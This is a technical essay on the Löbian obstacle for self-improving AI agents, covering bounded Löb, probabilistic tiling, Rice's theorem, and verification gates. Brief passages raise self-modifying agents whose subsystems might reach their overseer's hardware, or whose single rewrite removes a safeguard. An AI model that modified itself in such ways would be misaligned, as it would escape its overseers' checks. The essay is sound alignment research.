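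More recently, a reader of Demski's plans for research on tiling asked whether the Löbian obstacle adds unnecessary difficulty to safety work. The reader preferred to assume a learning algorithm with a fixed upper level and a lower level general enough to become very powerful, and thought this might make it easier to show that the AI would end up with desirable properties. Demski had by then lost interest in the proof-based approach and expected more from agents that reason with probabilities, but was not convinced that the fixed level would help. Demski's concern was that if people do not know which algorithm the lower level has learned, they cannot rule out that it contains agents with their own views on self-improvement. Demski also thought it was not enough to study what the system converges to, because interesting learning systems take too long to converge.

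The reader answered that good guarantees for the whole system would imply that such subsystems were too limited and well contained to start improving themselves. But someone would still have to prove this, and the proof would have to cover what the lower level might do to the upper one. Fixing M's code doesn't settle this, since O may be able to reach the machine M runs on.

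## What the argument assumes about the theory and the proof search

A designer who wants to keep all three requirements can try changing the logic instead. The argument so far assumes that T contains PA, that A0 may act on proofs of any length, and that A1 must prove A0 trustworthy before building it. It also mostly leaves out the order in which A0 considers its possible actions.

### Theories too weak for Gödel's theorem

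Löb's proof needs the three derivability conditions, and the usual proofs of those conditions require the theory to prove that certain large numbers exist. The proof of distributivity, for example, joins two proofs end to end. If each symbol contributes one digit to a proof's code, two proofs with 1,000-digit codes combine into a proof with a 2,000-digit code, which is about as large as the product of the two codes. A theory that cannot prove that every two numbers have a product therefore cannot show, at least in this way, that the combined proof exists.

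The logician Dan Willard has constructed theories with this weakness. Their basic operations include subtraction and division, which never give a result larger than the starting number. They express a + b = c as c − b = a, so they can state facts about sums without assuming that every sum exists. The weakest cannot even prove that every number has a successor.

Such a theory can have an axiom stating that the whole theory, including this axiom, is consistent. Adding an axiom like that to PA produces a contradiction. A simplified argument shows why the weak theory stays consistent. Code proofs as numbers so that each proof's code is larger than any number in the proof. Suppose the theory is inconsistent, and let p be the smallest code of a proof of 0 = 1. Now consider a model whose numbers stop at p − 1.

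- The theory's ordinary axioms hold in this world, because they are true of all numbers and never require a number larger than those they start from.
- The consistency axiom also holds, because no number below p codes a proof of 0 = 1.
- Every axiom in the proof is therefore true in this world, and so is the conclusion, 0 = 1. But 0 and 1 are different numbers there.

So no such p exists, and the theory is consistent. The argument would fail if the theory had the axiom "every number has a successor", because p − 1 has no successor in the imagined world.

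Other theories of Willard's prove that any two numbers have a sum, but not that they have a product. They prove a narrower kind of consistency, which covers only proofs by semantic tableaux. This method proves a sentence by splitting its negation into cases and refuting each one, and it cannot prove a lemma once and reuse it. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, reports that two of these constructions fail if one also assumes that every product exists. He continued this work in *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems from the Perspective of Analytic Tableaux* (2013).

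Yudkowsky and Herreshoff could not build agents on theories of this kind. One difficulty is that less follows from consistency in a weak theory than in PA. If PA proves that T is consistent, then it also proves that T's Π1 theorems are true, because a counterexample to a Π1 sentence would give a proof in T of the sentence's negation. That proof is much longer than the counterexample, so its code is a far larger number, and a weak theory may not prove that this number exists. A parent could then know that its successor will never prove 0 = 1 and still be unable to infer "the pressure stays low" from "the successor has proved that the pressure stays low".

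The parent would also struggle with ordinary program verification. A proof that a controller keeps a boiler safe forever normally uses the fact that every time step has a next one, and the weakest of these theories cannot prove that fact. With the tableau versions, the guarantee would not cover a successor that reuses its lemmas, as any practical theorem prover does.

### A limit on the length of proofs

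Now return to a T that contains PA, but suppose A0 considers only proofs of at most k symbols. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has such a proof. Then for any fixed k and any sentence φ:

T ⊢ □ₖφ → φ.

This holds because there are only finitely many strings of at most k symbols. If one of them is a proof of φ, then T proves φ, and the implication follows. If none is, T can prove that □ₖφ is false by cases, one for each string, and the implication again follows.

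This gives A1 the missing step in its argument for licensing A0. If A0 acts only on proofs of at most k symbols, it need consider only finitely many actions, since each must appear in such a proof. T proves step 2 for each of these actions, so A1 can license A0 even though both use T. For "write 3 and 5", a consistent T proves that A0 will find no proof that this action reaches the goal, unless A0 has already stopped for some other reason.

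Checking every string is infeasible, because an alphabet of 50 symbols and a limit of 1,000 symbols allow about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings. A much shorter proof uses a definition of truth. T cannot define truth for all its sentences, but it can for sentences up to a given complexity, and a proof of at most k symbols contains no formula longer than k symbols. T can therefore show that each line of such a proof is true, starting from the axioms. The definition gets longer as k increases, but the length of the whole argument grows only as a fixed power of k.

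Logicians have studied the case in which φ is 0 = 1, so that the sentence to prove is "no proof of at most k symbols ends in a contradiction". In the 1980s Pavel Pudlák established an upper bound of this kind for theories like PA. He and Harvey Friedman showed that the length of the proofs must grow at least as fast as some positive power of k. For a class of theories with finitely many axioms, Pudlák later narrowed the range to between k/(log k)² and k, up to constant factors.

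A parent with the stronger theory T+1 doesn't need such a long proof. T+1 includes the soundness schema for T, which covers proofs of every length, so the parent can prove □ₖφ → φ in a few lines plus the digits needed to write k.

### Löb's theorem with a limit

Could T also find a short proof that works for every k at once? If φ is the same sentence for every k, Löb's original theorem already answers this, because "for every k, □ₖφ → φ" is equivalent to □φ → φ. But a sentence about A0 may change with k, since k is part of A0's program. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for this case. Let p(k) be a sentence about k, and let f(k) be the limit on proof length:

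If T ⊢ for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), then for some number m, T ⊢ for every k > m, p(k).

The function f must be computable, and how fast it must grow depends on how many symbols T needs to prove that a proof of a given length exists. Critch expects this number to be roughly proportional to the length of the proof in realistic theorem provers. If so, f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k, and the theorem covers limits as low as √k.

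Suppose p(k) is the sentence "if A0 with limit k writes 3 and 5, then G", and f(k) is k. If A1 had a single proof of step 2 that covered every k, T would prove p(k) for every k above some m. Adding one line that substitutes a particular k would give a proof of p(k), so for large k the proof would fit easily within A0's limit. A0 could then find it and write 3 and 5, unless it had already acted on another proof. A parent therefore has to build a separate proof for each limit, and these proofs must get longer as the limit rises.

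*Working through a small tiling result* suggests in a footnote that Löb's theorem depends on one proof of fixed length showing that proofs of every length can be trusted. It adds that the theorem would not hold if a family of proofs were used instead, but that its author had no clear explanation for this.

Keeping track of the lengths in Löb's proof explains this. The sentence L is now "if L has a proof of at most g symbols, then φ". Near the end, T proves L and then proves that L is provable. With a length limit, this step works only if the proof of L, which contains the proof of □ₖφ → φ, has at most g symbols. If the proof of □ₖφ → φ is short, the proof of L is within the limit and T proves φ. If it is about k symbols long, the proof of L exceeds the limit and the argument fails.

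This also gives a minimum proof length. If Critch's estimate is right, g can be a fixed fraction of k. For any φ that T cannot prove, the proof of □ₖφ → φ must then be at least about that long. So A1 has to write a proof comparable in length to the longest one A0 could act on.

Writing the proof that licenses a successor can still take much less work than the successor's own search. Suppose, for illustration, that licensing a successor with limit k takes a proof of k² symbols. To license an A0 with a limit of a million symbols, A1 needs a proof of 10¹² symbols, about a terabyte of text. A1 can produce it by a fixed recipe, whereas A0 may have to search through an astronomical number of strings. So a parent can license a successor with a limited search without doing that search itself.

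But the limit falls from one generation to the next. If A1 can handle proofs of 10²⁴ symbols, its successor's limit is 10¹², the next one's is a million, then 1,000, then about 30. If the required proof length were only ten times k, the limit would fall by a factor of ten each generation, and the line would last about two dozen generations. All of these agents use the same theory, but each can use only shorter proofs than the one before. A1 cannot use this method to license an A0 whose better hardware can find proofs longer than A1 can handle.

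A fixed limit does help with the earlier case of a successor that relies on a proof that a safety proof exists. *Working through a small tiling result* notes that even bounded trust would be enough to accept such a successor.

### When the order of search decides

Löb's theorem can also help an agent. Critch used the bounded version to study programs that play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each program reads the other's code and cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the other will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate if k is large enough, though it may seem that they would wait for each other until their searches ran out. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, and all of them either guessed wrong or gave an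 invalid argument.

The copies cooperate when k is large. Let p(k) be the statement "the copies with limit k cooperate". Their code makes them cooperate if there is a proof that they do, so □ₖp(k) → p(k) holds for every k. The bounded theorem then implies p(k) for every large k. In the "write 3 and 5" case, however, nothing in A0's code would make the numbers multiply to 12 if there were a proof that they do.

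The earlier agents that can quit, continue or explode can use the same kind of argument. Each acts on the first claim in its list that PA proves. In that example, one agent quit because the next agent's list began with a claim about exploding. If every agent continues, the total from agent n onward approaches 2 × 2⁻ⁿ, which is 2 for agent 0, 1 for agent 1 and ½ for agent 2.

Suppose instead that each agent's list starts with the claim

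continuing brings at least 1.5 × 2⁻ⁿ.

Let S be the sentence "every agent continues", and reason in PA:

1. Suppose PA proves S.
2. PA then also proves that every agent gets more than 1.5 × 2⁻ⁿ by continuing, since the payments add up to more than that.
3. This is the first claim on each agent's list, so each agent finds it proved and continues.
4. Hence S holds.

So PA proves □S → S, and by Löb's theorem it proves S. All the agents continue, and none of them proves that PA is consistent.

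The possible inconsistency of PA no longer matters because an inconsistent PA would prove every claim, so each agent would act on the first one in its list. What matters is what that first action would be:

| First claim on the next agent's list | What the next agent would do if PA were inconsistent | What the present agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing brings at least some attainable amount. | Continue | Trust it and continue |
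| Quitting brings at least a small positive amount, followed by the same claim about continuing. | Quit | Continue, since it keeps its own payment |
| Exploding brings at least −5. | Explode | Quit, if its list includes a suitable value |

In the second row, the amount can be at most what the present agent is paid for continuing, so the present agent does well enough even if the next one quits at once.

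This is real trust between agents with the same theory, but it is fragile, because moving a single false claim to the top of one agent's list destroys the previous agent's trust. The designers also have to start the list with a suitable claim about continuing, so they must already know which action is good and roughly how much it brings. In the register world, they would need to know the right numbers in advance.

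### Whether trust has to be a theorem

Another response is to drop the demand that A1 prove A0's reasoning sound. According to a forum argument discussed earlier, an agent needs only to believe, outside its theory, that what it proves is true. The argument's author and a commenter clarified, in a long exchange, what that belief would have to do.

The author started from the idea that soundness concerns the relation between formulas and the things they describe. Stating it requires a map from formulas to things in the world, and the formulas do not describe this map. So the theory cannot state its own soundness, let alone prove it. Similarly, a chess program does not contain the assumption that its rules are the real rules of chess. On this view, Löb's theorem is correct, but it does not show that an agent cannot trust itself. The author thought that any definition of trust under which an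 agent fails to trust itself must be a bad one.

The commenter agreed that a theory cannot define truth for its own language, but pointed out that a stronger theory can define truth for a weaker theory's language. Turning the belief into an axiom therefore again gives the parent a stronger theory than its successor's.

The commenter kept asking what the belief would make the agent do differently. The author had said that the agent's reasoning would not change. If so, the commenter replied, the belief has no effect on what the agent does, and the 2013 proofs still apply to the agent.

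The commenter distinguished the rules that actually guide an agent's actions, which it "alieves", from the rules it explicitly endorses, which it believes. A simple proof-based agent that uses T alieves T but does not believe it. The commenter held that, to delegate a task, such an agent has to believe the rules that the other agent alieves. The author answered that an agent needs only to alieve what the other agent believes. If so, two agents can trust each other without either having a stronger theory.

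The author eventually proposed that both agents believe that T is sound but accept only proofs in T itself. The commenter saw two ways to read this. If only A0 is restricted to proofs in T, then A0 is weaker than A1, as in the stack of theories. If A1 is also restricted, then A1 cannot prove in T that building A0 is a good idea.

The author replied that whether A0's reasoning is valid is a separate problem from whether A0 will act on it as its parent would like, and that only the first had anything to do with Löb's theorem. But A1 can already settle the second problem by reading A0's code. It cannot prove that A0's reasoning is valid, and a belief outside T does not supply that proof.

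The commenter's objection therefore stands. The commenter did consider a more modest position from the exchange legitimate, namely that perhaps an agent should use formal proof as a tool and let some other process, such as learning from experience, decide when to rely on it. This position gives up on proof-based agents without showing that they can trust themselves.

### Agents that reason with probabilities

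In April 2013 Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues credit him for this but add that he did not use it to show that any agent would tile.

The proof can fail if □φ means "the agent gives φ a probability of at least 99%". Suppose the agent gives 99% to A and 99% to "if A, then B". There may be a 1% chance that A is false and a separate 1% chance that A is true but B is false, so B may have a probability of only 98%. This violates distributivity, which Löb's proof uses twice. The proof then no longer rules out trust, but that doesn't show that an agent will have it.

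The 2025 paper by Demski and colleagues gives a positive result, which they call a mathematical sketch. Its agents choose the action with the highest expected utility. It also uses a new definition of trust, under which an agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self. Under this definition, the agent leaves its later self alone unless it sees a better option, whereas A1 in the register world builds nothing until it has a proof in favour of building.

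The agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. They respond to each observation in the way they would have wanted to commit to before observing it. A policy lists a response for every possible observation. Some actions modify the agent by changing entries in this list. Each such action has a twin that looks the same from outside but leaves the list unchanged. For example, if the action is a robot rewiring itself with a soldering iron, the twin is the robot pretending to do so.

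In one version of the theory, UDT 1.1, the agent picks its whole policy at once. The proof that it tiles takes only a few lines. If the environment rewards an agent only for its outward behaviour, then for every policy that includes self-modification, an equally good policy behaves the same way without it, so the agent has no reason to prefer modifying itself. But this agent settles all its future choices in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later one, and the result does not satisfy the Vingean principle.

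UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, which allows trust but also poor coordination. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and the experimenter erases its memory of the first press. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, and it may end up with $5. The agent would want to rewrite itself to always press green.

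A first theorem for UDT 1.0 simply assumes that these problems do not arise. Demski and colleagues find it unsatisfying, since the agent then trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good. Their main theorem replaces this with five more detailed assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Each self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification. |
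| Fine-grained fairness | Modifying oneself is worth exactly as much as performing the harmless twin with the new response already in the policy. |
| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects at least as much from "whatever response my search for the best pair selects" as from the best pair of responses it could name. |
| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the best later response, considered alone, is also the later half of the best pair. |
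| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will choose by the UDT 1.0 rule, but need not know what it will choose. |

Suppose an agent can rewire itself on Monday so that it opens a valve on Tuesday. The proof compares this with leaving Tuesday's decision open:

1. By fairness, rewiring is worth as much as pretending to rewire on Monday and opening the valve on Tuesday anyway.
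2. This is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action on Monday and any named action on Tuesday.
3. By faith in joint argmax, that is worth no more than the best ordinary action on Monday followed by whatever the search for the best pair selects for Tuesday.
4. By action coordination, the agent can replace this selection with whatever its usual rule will choose on Tuesday.
5. The agent already knows that it will follow its usual rule. The value is therefore just that of the best ordinary action on Monday.

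So rewiring is never strictly better than the best ordinary action. The agent reaches this conclusion without working out what it will do on Tuesday, and Löb's theorem does not block the reasoning. However, the two may be equally good, and the theorem does not rule out rewiring in that case.

The argument depends heavily on faith in joint argmax. Like the soundness schema in the licensing argument, it lets the agent infer "the choice will be good" from "my later self will choose by this rule". Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move. They call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle, because the agent must either estimate the value of its choice as accurately as if it knew the choice, or overestimate it.

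The agent also needs expectations about its own expectations. In 2013, Christiano and his co-authors showed how to make such probabilities consistent, but not how to compute them. Demski and colleagues expect that a realistic theorem will have to build on logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. This method assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them over time. Its early probabilities can be almost arbitrary, which is a serious problem for an agent meant to act on what it would have wanted at the start. Demski and colleagues offer conjectures about how to fix this, but no theorem.

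### Learning to trust, and its limits

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption that the agent values its later choices correctly. If the agent undervalues them by at most ε and the other assumptions hold exactly, the same proof shows that it prefers a self-modification by at most ε, so the error does not grow.

The paper then considers an agent that makes the same kind of decision repeatedly and learns from the results. Under further assumptions, the agent's preference for self-modification falls to zero on average over time. One assumption is that the agent's response to one observation carries no information about its response to another. The paper offers two ways to avoid this assumption. The agent can settle for the best option within a restricted set of situations, or it can commit to trying every combination of ordinary actions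 infinitely often, but in a shrinking share of rounds.

A low average still allows exceptions. If the agent strongly prefers to rewrite itself only at rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on up to 1,000,000, that is seven rounds in a million. The average is tiny and keeps falling, but a single rewrite may be enough to remove a safeguard. The commitment to explore would also require the agent in the register world to keep writing 3 and 5, although less and less often, and lose $1,000 each time. If the agent controlled a boiler, the first such experiment might destroy it.

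The result also assumes that each modification changes one response and that the modified agent keeps the same system of probabilities. The paper leaves open what happens if a successor learns its own probabilities, which matters because A1 wanted to build a successor that does its own reasoning.

A reader of *Working through a small tiling result* suggested a simpler use of probability. One could accept a small chance of failure that shrinks with each generation, instead of requiring certainty that each successor is safe. If the chance is 0.5% for the first successor, 0.25% for the second, and keeps halving, the chance that any successor fails stays below 1%, however many there are.

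The post's author agreed that a realistic system might need a condition of this kind, but asked why one should trust the probabilities. Logical induction offers a partial answer, since its predictions come to agree with what it expects its own later predictions to be. This is guaranteed only in the long run, and it can still make any finite number of bad predictions. The author also suspected that whatever works with probabilities could work with logic too, once someone finds the missing pieces. Even if the allowed risk shrinks, a parent still needs a way to establish that a cleverer successor has only a 0.25% chance of failing. The parent would have to judge reasoning that it has not yet seen, as A1 does.

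## Why this is not the undecidability of checking programs

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) rightly lists the Löbian obstacle and Rice's theorem as separate obstacles to self-improvement, though people often take the first for a case of the second. To license a successor, a parent has to prove something about what a program will do, and Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. The Löbian obstacle limits something different, and the usual way around Rice's theorem does not get around Löb's theorem.

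### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Gordon Rice proved the theorem in his doctoral dissertation of 1951. It concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "it prints 1 when given 0". Properties of the program's text, such as "it contains the word *if*", are easy to check and do not count. A property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem states:

For any nontrivial property of what programs compute, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether it has the property.

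The proof relies on Alan Turing's result of 1936 that no algorithm solves the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Suppose an algorithm could recognise the programs that print 1 when given 0. To find out whether a program M stops on an input w, one could write this new program:

Ignore the input and run M on w. If M stops, print 1.

The new program prints 1 when given 0 if and only if M stops on w, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the same argument for an arbitrary property. The argument also applies to boiler safety, since a controller that keeps the pressure steady while it runs M, and exceeds the limit if M ever stops, is safe if and only if M never stops.

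Rice's theorem does not show that any particular program is impossible to check. For one fixed program, some algorithm gives the right answer, because either "always print yes" or "always print no" is correct. Finding out which one requires proving something about that program, and the theorem does not rule out such a proof.

A checker can also avoid the theorem by sometimes answering "don't know". Suppose a tool divides the boiler's possible pressures into four bands, the highest of which is above the limit. It lists every move between bands that the controller might cause, including some that never happen. If no series of moves leads from the starting band to the highest one, the controller is safe. If one does, the tool answers "don't know", because the series may include moves that never happen. The engineer can then use narrower bands or rewrite the controller.

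An agent building a successor needs a proof about that successor only, and it can reject every candidate for which it finds no proof. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) overlooks this option. It argues that an agent with limited resources has no general procedure for deciding whether a program meets a certain definition of general intelligence, and concludes that an agent cannot certify that its successor meets it.

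### Four differences

In the register world, A1 has to judge only one candidate, A0, rather than arbitrary programs, and it has read all of A0's code.

| | Rice's theorem | Löbian obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Which programs does it affect? | No particular program, only the class of all programs | A program that acts on any proof it finds in T, even if its code is short and fully understood |
| What is missing? | An algorithm that is right about every program | A proof in T that T's proofs can be relied on |
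| Does a stronger theory help? | It settles more cases, but never all of them | Yes. A parent that uses T+1 can license A0 |
| Does restricting the design help? | Yes. Engineers can keep to programs they know how to verify | Only if the restriction changes what the agents rely on |

As the third row shows, the obstacle prevents a parent from fully certifying its successor only when the parent's theory is not stronger than the successor's. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* therefore overstates the result when it says that the obstacle forbids full certification of a successor.

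Making A0's code simpler does not help (fourth row). Even if A0 searched for proofs by going through all strings of symbols in order of length, and A1 verified every instruction in A0's code, A1 still could not infer "b leads to G" from "T proves that b leads to G". Some other restrictions do help, such as a limit on the length of the proofs A0 may use.

### Programs that engineers can verify

Engineers work around Rice's theorem by choosing which programs to write and which statements to prove about them. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core that its developers designed with a proof in mind. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Pre-QED* that it took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify.

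The effort required has now fallen sharply. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in a project with the company Theorem, its language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries' developers did not have to prepare them for verification, because they already maintained short test programs that call a library with random input to see whether it crashes. In the method Lim and colleagues describe, a tool turns each test program into a theorem stating that the program never crashes, and Claude writes a proof in the proof assistant Rocq. A small, separate part of Rocq then checks the proof, which is typically about 600,000 lines long. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the theorem for the new version.

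The project covered 239 of these test programs. Each theorem is about one program and inputs smaller than 64 MB. The number of such inputs is finite but has more than 150 million digits, so only a proof can cover them all.

The gap in these proofs has nothing to do with undecidability. Lim and colleagues give the example of a library that reads data from a stream. Its test program opens the stream, reads once and closes it, and one can prove that this never crashes. But if a user reads a 64-byte stream in two chunks of 40 bytes, the library fails to reduce the second request to the remaining 24 bytes and reads 16 bytes past the end. The theorem is true, but it covers only one way of using the library, so it misses this fault. Lim and colleagues propose test programs that cover every permitted order of calls, and have published them for 29 libraries, but they expect proofs about these programs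 to be harder.

Success on this scale does not remove the Löbian obstacle. A theorem such as "this program never crashes" is not about provability, and people rely on it only after the checker has accepted a finished proof. The project also does not prove that Rocq's proofs are reliable. Lim and colleagues list the soundness of the proof checker among the things we have to trust, along with the compiler and the hardware.

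Suppose someone used the same method on an A0 that acts on Rocq proofs. Claude might well prove that A0 never crashes and that it writes to the registers only after its checker has accepted a proof. This is the first step of the licensing argument. The obstacle is in the next step, which needs the soundness schema for Rocq's own theory. If that theory is consistent, Rocq cannot prove the schema, however easy it becomes to produce proofs.

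### Deciding whether a change is an improvement

A more recent impossibility result looks closer to the Löbian obstacle, because it concerns programs that change themselves. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, consider a gate, an automatic procedure that looks at the current program p and a proposed replacement q and always answers "accept" or "reject". In their simplest case, a program scores 1 if it prints 1 when given 0, and otherwise scores 0. They ask for two guarantees:

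- The gate never accepts a replacement that isn't an improvement (soundness).
- The gate never rejects one that is (completeness).

A gate can easily give either guarantee alone, by rejecting everything or accepting everything. Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can give both. Their proof uses the recursion theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, which does for programs roughly what the diagonal lemma does for sentences. The theorem states that for any mechanical way of transforming programs, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. One can therefore write a program as if it had access to its own code.

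Let p be a program that prints 0, and let q be this program:

Run the gate on p and q. If it accepts q, print 0. If it rejects q, print 1.

The gate is wrong about q whether it accepts or rejects it. If it accepts q, then q prints 0 and is no improvement, and if it rejects q, then q prints 1 and is an improvement.

Once p is fixed, being an improvement is a nontrivial property of what q computes, so Rice's theorem already rules out a perfect gate, as Moser and colleagues point out. The recursion theorem also provides, for each gate, an explicit candidate that the gate gets wrong. They use the recursion theorem again for an easier task, in which a search procedure only has to pick one improvement from a list whenever the list contains one. The list can consist of useless programs and one program that prints 0 if the procedure picks it and 1 if it doesn't. The procedure then either picks a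 program that is no improvement or misses the only improvement.

Letting the gate toss coins does not help. If a gate were right with probability at least two thirds in every case, one could try all its possible coin tosses and take the more likely answer, which would always be right. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists.

Limits on time and on the number of candidates make the problem decidable. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it prints 1 within a million steps, and the gate considers at most 100 candidates, each generated within a fixed time. The gate can then run them all. The self-referential candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the entire search, including a million-step test of itself, within its own million steps. The limits may vary from case to case, as long as the gate can compute them beforehand.

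The guarantee then covers only the limited score. Moser and colleagues show how far that score can drift from the real one. In their example with ten tasks, the first program solves all of them, but too slowly to get any credit. Each update makes the program fast at one more task and unable to solve another. After five updates, the limited score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. The gate approved every update, and no candidate was designed to trick it.

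A1 faces a different problem. Nobody built A0 to defeat A1's judgement, and A1 may reject any number of other programs. Testing A0 for a limited time would not help, because even if A1 runs it for a million steps and sees nothing go wrong, A1 learns nothing about a proof that A0 finds later.

### Changes that bring their own proofs

A gate that gives up completeness can still be useful. It can require a valid proof with every proposed change. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes this for systems that modify themselves. Only the gate has to be reliable, and it can be small, while the proposals can come from an untrusted person, language model or search program.

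In Amin's main example, the system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The program it is running can change the interpreter's rule for applying a function. The gate requires a proof, checked by the proof assistant Lean, that the change is a conservative extension, which roughly means that whatever worked before still gives the same result. One proposed change lets a number act as a function that multiplies, so that "2 applied to 3 and 4" gives 24. The gate accepts this change because the expression did not work before and 1 + 2 is still 3. Another proposed change doubles every numerical result. The gate rejects it because 1 + 2 would become 6, so no valid proof can exist.

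Löb's theorem does not block the gate, because the gate checks every proof before it acts, as Weaver's machine M could do with its assistant's proofs. Any series of conservative changes also leaves the system a conservative extension of the original, and this is easy to prove. The general theorem assumes that the changes are conservative, so it does not need the soundness schema for Lean. The gate can admit any number of changes without ever moving to a weaker theory.

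The drawback is that every change needs a new proof, which matters less now that language models can write proofs easily. Something must also stay in place to check the proofs. Amin's gate isn't entirely fixed, since the system can change a gate's rules through another gate one level up. Suppose someone proposes a new lower gate that will go on admitting changes by itself. The upper gate may require only a proof that the new gate checks Lean proofs correctly, which is ordinary program verification. If it requires a proof that every change the new gate will ever admit is conservative, the proposer has to reason about Lean proofs that nobody has seen yet. A proof in Lean that relied on the conclusions of all such proofs being true would need the soundness schema for Lean's own theory, so the obstacle returns. Amin leaves the proof theory of such repeated reflection open.

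### Where the two limits meet

Moser and colleagues point out that a gate which insists on proofs must miss infinitely many real improvements. The reason connects undecidability with incompleteness.

A computer can list all the theorems of T by generating strings of symbols and keeping those that are proofs. If T were sound and proved "this program never stops" for every program that never stops, an algorithm could solve the halting problem by running a program while searching the theorems of T for the statement that it never stops. Eventually either the program would stop or the theorem would appear, and because T is sound, the answer would be right. No algorithm solves the halting problem, so if T is sound, there is some program that never stops but that T cannot prove never stops.

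The gate misses improvements for some current programs that never stop. Any replacement that prints 1 improves on such a program, but only because the current program never prints 1, and a sound T cannot prove this in every case. The gate must miss infinitely many improvements, because if it missed only finitely many, one could add them to its list by hand and make the list complete, which is impossible.

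This argument applies to T+1 and to every other sound theory whose proofs a computer can check, so a stronger theory never settles all cases. But it does not show which cases T misses, or whether any of them involve programs that people would want to build. Gödel's second theorem gives one example. If T is consistent, a program that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in T will never find one, but T cannot prove this. Nor can T prove the true claim that A0 never writes 3 and 5, unless A0 stops for some other reason first. The Löbian obstacle is therefore a case of incompleteness that an agent meets as soon as it tries to approve a successor of its own design.

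Each difficulty can occur without the other. Willard's weak theories can prove their own consistency, but if their axioms are true, the halting argument still applies, and some programs run forever without the theories being able to prove it. In the chocolate game, programs can use an oracle to check whether PA proves a sentence. This oracle solves the halting problem for ordinary programs, because the programs that PA proves stop are exactly those that do stop. But the program that accepts whatever PA proves to be a winner still rejects itself.

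## Whether people face the same limit

Most mathematicians who use PA also believe that whatever it proves is true. A proof-based agent that uses PA has no general way to reach that conclusion, but an agent that uses ZFC can reach it. People who explain why they trust PA usually give much the same argument as the ZFC agent would. They think of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and find that the axioms describe them correctly. Their trust in PA shows that their mathematics goes beyond PA, but not that they have an ability that proof-based agents lack. Löb's theorem becomes relevant to people if some theory T covers *everything* in arithmetic that they would ever accept.

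### Lucas's game

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that no such theory exists. A machine has a definite list of starting assumptions and types of operation. These can be written as axioms and rules, so the sentences of arithmetic that the machine produces as true are the theorems of a formal theory. If the theory is consistent, the machine never produces the theory's Gödel sentence, which is true exactly when the theory does not prove it. A person who follows Gödel's argument can see that the sentence is true. Lucas concluded that the machine is not an adequate model of the person's mind.

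He described the dispute as a game. The mechanist, who believes that the mind is a machine, must first specify one particular machine. Lucas answers with its Gödel sentence. The mechanist can add that sentence as an axiom, but the result is a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. Even if the mechanist adds a "Gödelizing operator" that supplies such sentences forever, a finite rule still describes the new machine, so Lucas can answer again. Since T proves that its Gödel sentence is equivalent to "T is consistent", the game produces a series much like T+1, T+2 and so on, with only a consistency statement added at each level.

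David Lewis objected in 1969 that Lucas had no general way to recognise which sentences this method yields. High in the stack, for example, one has to judge whether a complicated notation stands for an ordinal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas replied that he needs only one sentence for each machine. He does need only one, but he also has to know that it is true.

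### Whether we know that we are consistent

Gödel's argument shows only that if T is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. T proves this conditional too, so Lucas can outdo the machine only if he knows that T is consistent. If T is PA, he has good grounds for thinking so. But if the mechanist offers T as a description of Lucas's own reasoning, Lucas has to know that his reasoning is consistent.

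If Lucas is a consistent machine, he cannot prove his own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Hilary Putnam raised this objection in conversation before Lucas published, and Lucas also found it in a 1957 text by the logician Hartley Rogers. Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, so Lucas could not point to a sentence that such a machine fails to prove.

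Lucas replied that our inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". People who notice that they have contradicted themselves take something back, whereas an inconsistent machine could assert anything. He considered a machine that conceals its inconsistency by rejecting the longer of any two conflicting proofs. He thought this irrational, because the machine would accept a rule of inference in one argument and reject it in another. He admitted that our arithmetic might contain a contradiction too obscure for anyone to have found, as naive set theory did, but said that we would then revise our axioms. He also thought that we must assume our own consistency to think at all, and that we can decide to be consistent by resolving to remove any contradiction we find.

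None of this shows that T is consistent, which Lucas needs because the Gödel sentence is true only if T is consistent. A program can also follow a policy of removing contradictions, and following it does not show that none remain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we might be inconsistent even if thinking requires us to assume we are consistent.

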